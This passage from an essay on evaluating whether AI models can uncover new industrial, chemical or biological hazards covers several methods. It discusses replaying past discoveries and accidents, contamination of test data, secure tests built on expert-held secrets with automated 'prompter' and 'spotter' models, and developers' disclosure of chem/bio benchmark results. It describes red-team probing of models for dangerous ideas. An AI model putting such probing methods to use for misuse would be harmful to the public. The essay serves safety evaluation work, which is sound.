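| Expert secret in a secure setting | Probably not | Closely, if the questions give nothing away | Potentially very high | Only through a trusted third party |

### Waiting for publication, or choosing a safer task

Esvelt's mirror life experiment used a finding that was held back until publication, and anyone can now read his questions, marking scheme and scores. But nobody can schedule such a test, because it depends on experts being about to publish a hazard. Hazards that experts consider too dangerous to publish never become available for such tests.

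A related approach is to ask the model to predict future events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes this as the ideal way to test a forecaster, because nobody knows the answers yet, but warns that the answers can take months or years to arrive. By then the model may be obsolete. A good warning about a hazard can also prevent the harm that would have proved it right, as with the ozone hole.

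Stand-in tasks avoid the wait, and testers can usually publish them. The crop disease exercise was one, and the tests with sensor readings and HAZOP worksheets can also be used this way. Some protective tasks still carry some risk, since a plan to resist an engineered disease has to include some information about the disease.

The main weakness of a stand-in test is that it assumes the skill carries over to real discovery. A model might write an excellent plan for protecting crops and still never notice that two ordinary facts together make a chemical plant dangerous. The obvious check is to compare the same models' scores on the stand-in and on a real discovery test, but that requires running the riskier test that the stand-in was meant to replace.

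### Replaying discoveries from the literature

Researchers in literature-based discovery have used replay for decades. In the simplest version, they give a program only the literature from before a known discovery and see how high it ranks that discovery. The searches that ranked fish oil 1,025th and 45th worked this way. Thilakaratne and colleagues found that this was by far the most common kind of test.

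Moreau (2023), in *Literature-based discovery*, argues that rediscovering known findings is a poor test of a discovery program. Researchers have relied on much the same handful of discoveries for three decades, so they know the answers while they build their programs. Even the original choice of topics was not neutral, because Swanson had both Raynaud's syndrome and migraine. Moreau compares the method to a clinical study with too few patients to be conclusive. *LION LBD*, which describes a search tool for cancer research, tries to widen the choice with 50 candidate discoveries collected from articles published between 2006 and 2016.

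Time slicing produces a much larger test. Researchers choose a cutoff year, give the program everything published up to then, and treat every pair of concepts that first appears together afterwards as a discovery it should have predicted. They can then calculate recall, the share of those discoveries that the program predicted.

The same calculation would work for accidents. In an invented example, researchers collect documents written before an accident at each of 20 industrial sites. A model lists ten possible hazards for each site, 200 in all, and its lists include the actual cause of eight of the accidents.

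Recall = accidents the model anticipated ÷ accidents in the test = 8 ÷ 20 = 40 per cent

Some of the other 192 suggestions may describe real hazards that have not yet hurt anyone. Precision is therefore at least 8 ÷ 200, or 4 per cent, but the true figure can't be known without investigating the rest. The 40 per cent recall covers only hazards that led to accidents, not all the hazards at these sites. A model can also raise its recall just by writing longer lists. If it suggested 1,000 hazards per site, it might anticipate 19 of the 20 accidents, but no safety team could use a list that long.

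*Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery* (Preiss and Stevenson, 2017) reports a test in which a program used medical articles up to the end of 2005 to predict which pairs of concepts researchers would first connect between 2006 and 2015. There were 1,193,495 such pairs. With light filtering, the program found 44 per cent of them, but it proposed more than a billion pairs, of which only 0.05 per cent were right. A stricter filter, which ignored links through very widely connected concepts, cut the list to 131 million. The share of proposals that were right rose to 0.16 per cent, but the program found only 18 per cent of the pairs.

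Preiss and Stevenson expected low precision because some of the program's proposals may be real connections that nobody had found by 2015, and others are too obvious for anyone to publish. Moreau objects that pairs of terms that appear together in later papers are a poor guide to discovery. Two terms can appear together by chance, as the Ebola virus and professional burnout have done, or because one is very general, as with Alzheimer's disease and "elderly". A program that predicts such pairs is learning which words appear together, and its score is weak evidence of whether it would make another discovery like the one about fish oil.

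A correct pair may also have the wrong explanation. When Preiss and Stevenson tried to reproduce Swanson's discovery, their program at first connected fish oil to Raynaud's through only two concepts, "operating theatre" and "set of teeth". Most of the stricter filters removed both concepts, and the connection disappeared. A scorer who looked only at the pair would have recorded the first result as a success. The explanation matters even more for hazards, because a safety team can't prevent an accident without knowing how it would happen.

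### GIANTS and the problem of choosing what to combine

A newer paper, *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models can explain the connection. Its benchmark was built from 17,839 research papers in fields from computer science and physics to economics. For each paper, a language model picked out two earlier "parent" papers whose ideas the later paper combined. The model under test reads summaries of the parents and must state the later paper's main insight. Another model rates how closely the answer matches that insight, from 1 (unrelated) to 10 (the same idea).

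Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4.43, slightly below the 4.75 of Qwen3-4B, a far smaller open model. He-Yueya and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on thousands of examples, rewarding it for answers closer to the real insight, and its average rose to 5.97. On their scale, a score of 5 or 6 means the answer partly overlaps with the real idea but misses at least one central mechanism or gets an assumption wrong. So even the best model usually fell short of the discovery it was supposed to reconstruct, although it was given the two most relevant papers.

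Supplying these papers removes the hardest part of a search for unknown hazards. Someone who has both the flood map and the peroxide data has already chosen one pair out of perhaps 50 million. He-Yueya and colleagues recognise this and describe choosing the parents as a separate problem, which they left aside. In Swanson's terms, GIANTS is a closed search. Its design also doesn't require the two parents to come from different fields.

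The benchmark also rewards only the idea that somebody published, although two papers can lead to many good ones. The model that rated the answers agreed fairly well with two doctoral students (a correlation of 0.76 over 60 answers), which supports its judgement of similarity, but an idea with a low score could still be good.

Success on a test is even less like discovery when the testers supply a list of possible answers. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into forecasting questions. Given four possible approaches to a problem, GPT-5.4 picked the one that later succeeded 79 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. When it had to propose its own approach, its answers scored an average of only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity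 to the real one. It did no better than a coin toss at predicting whether an advance would happen at all, and always answering "no" would have scored higher.

GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model, but the gap between choosing an answer and proposing one is still a reason for caution when writing hazard tests. A multiple-choice question about Crosby would have to list the flooded generators as an option, and Arkema's engineers had no such list. Models also did better when they could search for background from before the cutoff, but they still made many errors, which gives some support to the sceptics' view that knowledge is only part of the problem.

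### Replaying accidents

No published benchmark appears to test whether a model can foresee an industrial accident from only the documents that existed before it. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest one, HypoArena, which is built from 988 finished reports in six fields, including safety investigations. Each model received the facts from a report, without the conclusions or statements about causes, and suggested explanations worth investigating. A judge model then compared the suggestions in pairs.

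The benchmark also included the explanations from the original reports as an anonymous competitor. These came fourth of 16 overall, behind two Claude models and GPT-5.4, and second in safety investigation. Models can therefore write explanations that another model prefers to the experts' own, but the judge may prefer them because they are clearer or more varied rather than closer to the truth. Zhong and colleagues had people check a sample of the cases for quality, and 92 per cent passed, but the sample included no safety investigations.

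More importantly, the model starts with the information that something went wrong and with facts that investigators gathered afterwards. Explaining why trailers caught fire is much easier than predicting it in 2016, when nobody had a reason to consider flood depths and trailer fuel tanks together. Most of what the public knows about Arkema's internal documents comes from the CSB's investigation, so even if researchers used only documents from before the hurricane, they would be using ones that investigators selected after learning what happened.

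A company can replay its own past with better information. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a Google pilot in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of one of the company's services. They found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". They were analysing a real system and could compare their results with the company's incident records. But a human replay can be contaminated too, because people who work for a company may already know about its past failures.

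### When the model already knows the answer

Contamination is the most serious weakness of replay. Most famous discoveries and accidents happened long before the cutoff date of a current model's training text, so asking the model to predict the Crosby fire from older documents may only test its recall of the CSB report.

GIANTS separates old papers from new ones only in the extra training. He-Yueya and colleagues trained their model on papers from before July 2023 and tested it on later ones, but Qwen3-4B and the Gemini models are more recent than that and may already have been trained on many of the test papers. Their modest scores suggest that they were not simply reproducing memorized answers, but it is hard to say how well they would have done without any exposure.

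Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't solve the problem, because models can't reliably judge when their own knowledge dates from (*All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, 2026). Date limits on web searches also let some later material through. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, a search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 still returned signs of later events.

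The choice of question can also reveal the answer. If researchers ask about a flood at one obscure chemical plant, a model may infer from the question alone that the flood mattered. The invented test with 20 sites has this fault because every site had an accident.

A common check is to compare a model's scores on cases from before and after its cutoff. *InquiTree* (2026) reports that research agents did worse on papers published after their cutoffs, and interprets this as a weakness in dealing with truly new problems. Suppose 12 accidents in the invented test happened before the cutoff and eight after, and the model anticipated seven of the earlier ones (58 per cent) but only one of the later ones (13 per cent). A natural conclusion would be that the model had remembered the earlier accidents.

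*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that a model can do better on older questions without having memorised the answers. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on forecasting questions whose answers became known only after the models' cutoffs. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, a pattern that testers usually take as a sign of contamination. The likely reason is that a model knows more about the world near its cutoff than about the world a year later. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate this effect from memorisation, however many questions testers add.

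They also show that a faint memory can distort a score badly. Suppose a model with no inside knowledge would give a 40 per cent chance to an event that did happen. Its error is 0.6, and the usual penalty is the square of the error, 0.36. If traces of later news move the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70 per cent, the error is 0.3 and the penalty only 0.09. In general, if leaked information moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth, the share of the penalty it removes is

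1 − (1 − *w*)²

At *w* = 0.5 this is 75 per cent, and at *w* = 0.3 it is 51 per cent. The distortion is largest for events that surprised forecasters and that the training text covered heavily. Researchers would most like to replay well-known accidents and scientific warnings, but these usually meet both conditions and so are the most likely to mislead them.

This makes small spot checks less reassuring. *IdeaScientist* (2026) gave five models the titles of ten papers published after the study's chosen date and asked what each paper said. It found no reliable recall, but acknowledged that this did not prove the models knew none of the papers in the test. A model that can't describe a paper from its title may still have learned its main finding from another source.

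Zhang and Stadie recommend adding information from outside the test rather than abandoning replay. One option is to look for a sudden change in accuracy at the cutoff, because memory stops there while real ability should change gradually. Another is to compare the model with a similar one that finished training before the events. Both methods detected leaks that Zhang and Stadie had planted. In leading models, they found one sign of leakage at a cutoff, and no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models whose scores had looked suspicious. These methods need many dated questions, and 20 accidents would probably be too few.

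The strictest solution is to train a model only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one whose training text ends in that year. The researchers checked whether later text had leaked in by testing the model's knowledge of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. They had to test events from before and after 1913 because a model that recalls neither would seem free of leaks even if later text had got in. Researchers can test such a model on later discoveries with almost no contamination, but the results are weak evidence of what a current model, trained on vastly more text, could find.

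### Secrets in a secure setting

Testing a model on a threat that only a few experts know about avoids most of these problems, since the threat is unlikely to appear in the model's training data. Esvelt (2025) suggested that AI companies invite leading biologists with private concerns to question new models, in a setting that a trusted third party has certified as secure. The biologists would learn whether a model could reveal the threat they had in mind, and the company could add safeguards without publishing what the threat was.

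This would be the most direct test of whether a model could reveal a dangerous new idea, but Esvelt doubted it would be easy to run. Companies release new models often, and it would be hard to recruit the right experts each time and protect what they know. The experts would also be aware of the threats, so their questions might give away the answer, as Esvelt feared his own had done.

He proposed a version that would need less of the experts' time. Models he called "prompters" would hold a very large number of conversations with the new model about creative misuse. Others, called "spotters", would read the transcripts in a secure setting. Leading biologists would each train one spotter to recognise one privately known threat. If a spotter found its threat in a transcript, the system would alert the biologist who had trained it, who could help establish how easily the new model revealed the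 threat. The company could then protect that model or a more capable successor.

This separates asking from recognising. A prompter without access to the secret can't hint at it, so an answer that a spotter flags is better evidence of discovery than Esvelt's own conversation with Sonnet. The spotters can also process far more text than any panel of experts.

But a spotter that raises no alarm shows only that one known threat did not come up in those conversations. The model might have described a different threat that nobody had trained a spotter to recognise. False alarms could also outnumber real ones, as in the example with a million links, and each would take up a busy expert's time. Each spotter would also contain its trainer's secret in some form, so anyone who stole it, or could query it freely, might work out which threat it was trained to detect. Esvelt offered the system as a future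 direction and did not report a trial of it.

Outsiders would have to take the results largely on trust, because they could not see the threat, the transcripts or the reason for an alarm. A company would also have an incentive to report that no alarm had occurred. The value of such a test therefore depends on who else can see the evidence.

### What developers disclose

The STREAM standard gives developers a way to report sensitive tests without publishing everything. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set it out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and other organisations. It covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test chemical and biological ability.

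Developers should explain which danger a test relates to, what score would indicate or rule out that danger, and how they wrote and graded the questions, with a sample question and answer. They should also name the exact version of the model, describe any safeguards that were active, and explain how hard they tried to get the model to perform well. They should report scores with a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with human experts. They should also say what evidence would change their conclusion, whether anyone disagreed with it, and how long they had to consider the results before release.

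McCaslin and colleagues accept that some of this could help an attacker. They recommend that the developer leave the sensitive details out of the report, show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that party's statement in the report. Outsiders probably can't expect more than this when a test depends on secret information.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. All three reports predate the standard and were among the most detailed of their time. There were seven criteria that none of them met. No report included a sample question from its benchmarks, a full description of how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or a specific account of what would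 prove its conclusions wrong.

Such omissions can change what a result seems to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59 per cent on a test of practical virology in which models chose one correct answer. SecureBio later used the recommended version, in which models had to identify all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44 per cent against 35 for o1, a difference the easier format had hidden. Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the others.

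Developers have good reason to withhold questions, since some could reveal dangerous information and any published question may end up in the next model's training data. Reed and colleagues point out that readers would learn a great deal from a single example, with sensitive parts removed if necessary, and that publishing it would do the developer little harm. The Opus 4 report gave no example, so readers could not tell whether its 33 private questions about biological weapons required reasoning or only recalling facts.

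STREAM covers how developers report a test, not how good the test is. It leaves out red teaming and human uplift studies, which provide much of the evidence on whether models can produce original ideas. A company could follow the standard fully and still report very little about discovery.

This gap matters for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the scarce expertise a well-resourced team would need to create a new chemical or biological weapon. Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that this conclusion was probably right, but objected that it relied too heavily on slow, subjective judgements by a few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in some tests, and only three assessed the chemical risk.

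The reviewers also thought that one automated test might have underestimated the model. Human participants had two to three hours for a biology design task, while the model could use up to one million tokens (units of text), worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. They found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to assess the chemical and biological risks before release, though it had done so for other risks. They recommended more experts, new automated tests and independent access to the unpublished evidence.

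Automated tests would be quicker and easier to repeat, but they could not fully replace the experts, because it was mainly people who noticed how rarely Mythos 5.1 produced anything original. The reviewers make a stronger case for independent access. A third party could read the transcripts and judge whether the experts had been fair, without anything dangerous being made public.

### Testing for accidents and for misuse

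Replay is the best design for accidental hazards. Investigators have published many accident reports, old cases usually give an attacker little new help, and other researchers can check the scores. The best cases are recent accidents that the model cannot have read about, though there are fewer of them. Stand-in tasks are a useful addition because testers can produce as many as they need. Testers still need to take care with operating plants, since their drawings might reveal a weakness that nobody has repaired.

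Secure tests that use hazards known only to experts come closest to measuring whether a model could help an attacker discover one, provided that an independent body can examine the tests. Testing a model on a finding withheld until publication is safer and easier to check, but the opportunity seldom arises. Developers can use stand-in tasks for routine monitoring between these tests, as long as they don't treat a low score as proof that a model is safe.

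The two purposes also need different scores. A safety team wants high recall, because any hazard it misses may hurt someone, but it also needs a list short enough to investigate. A developer worried about misuse needs to know whether the model can ever reveal a catastrophic threat. A model that did so in one conversation out of 10,000 would be almost useless to the safety team, but it could be enough for a patient attacker who could recognise the answer.
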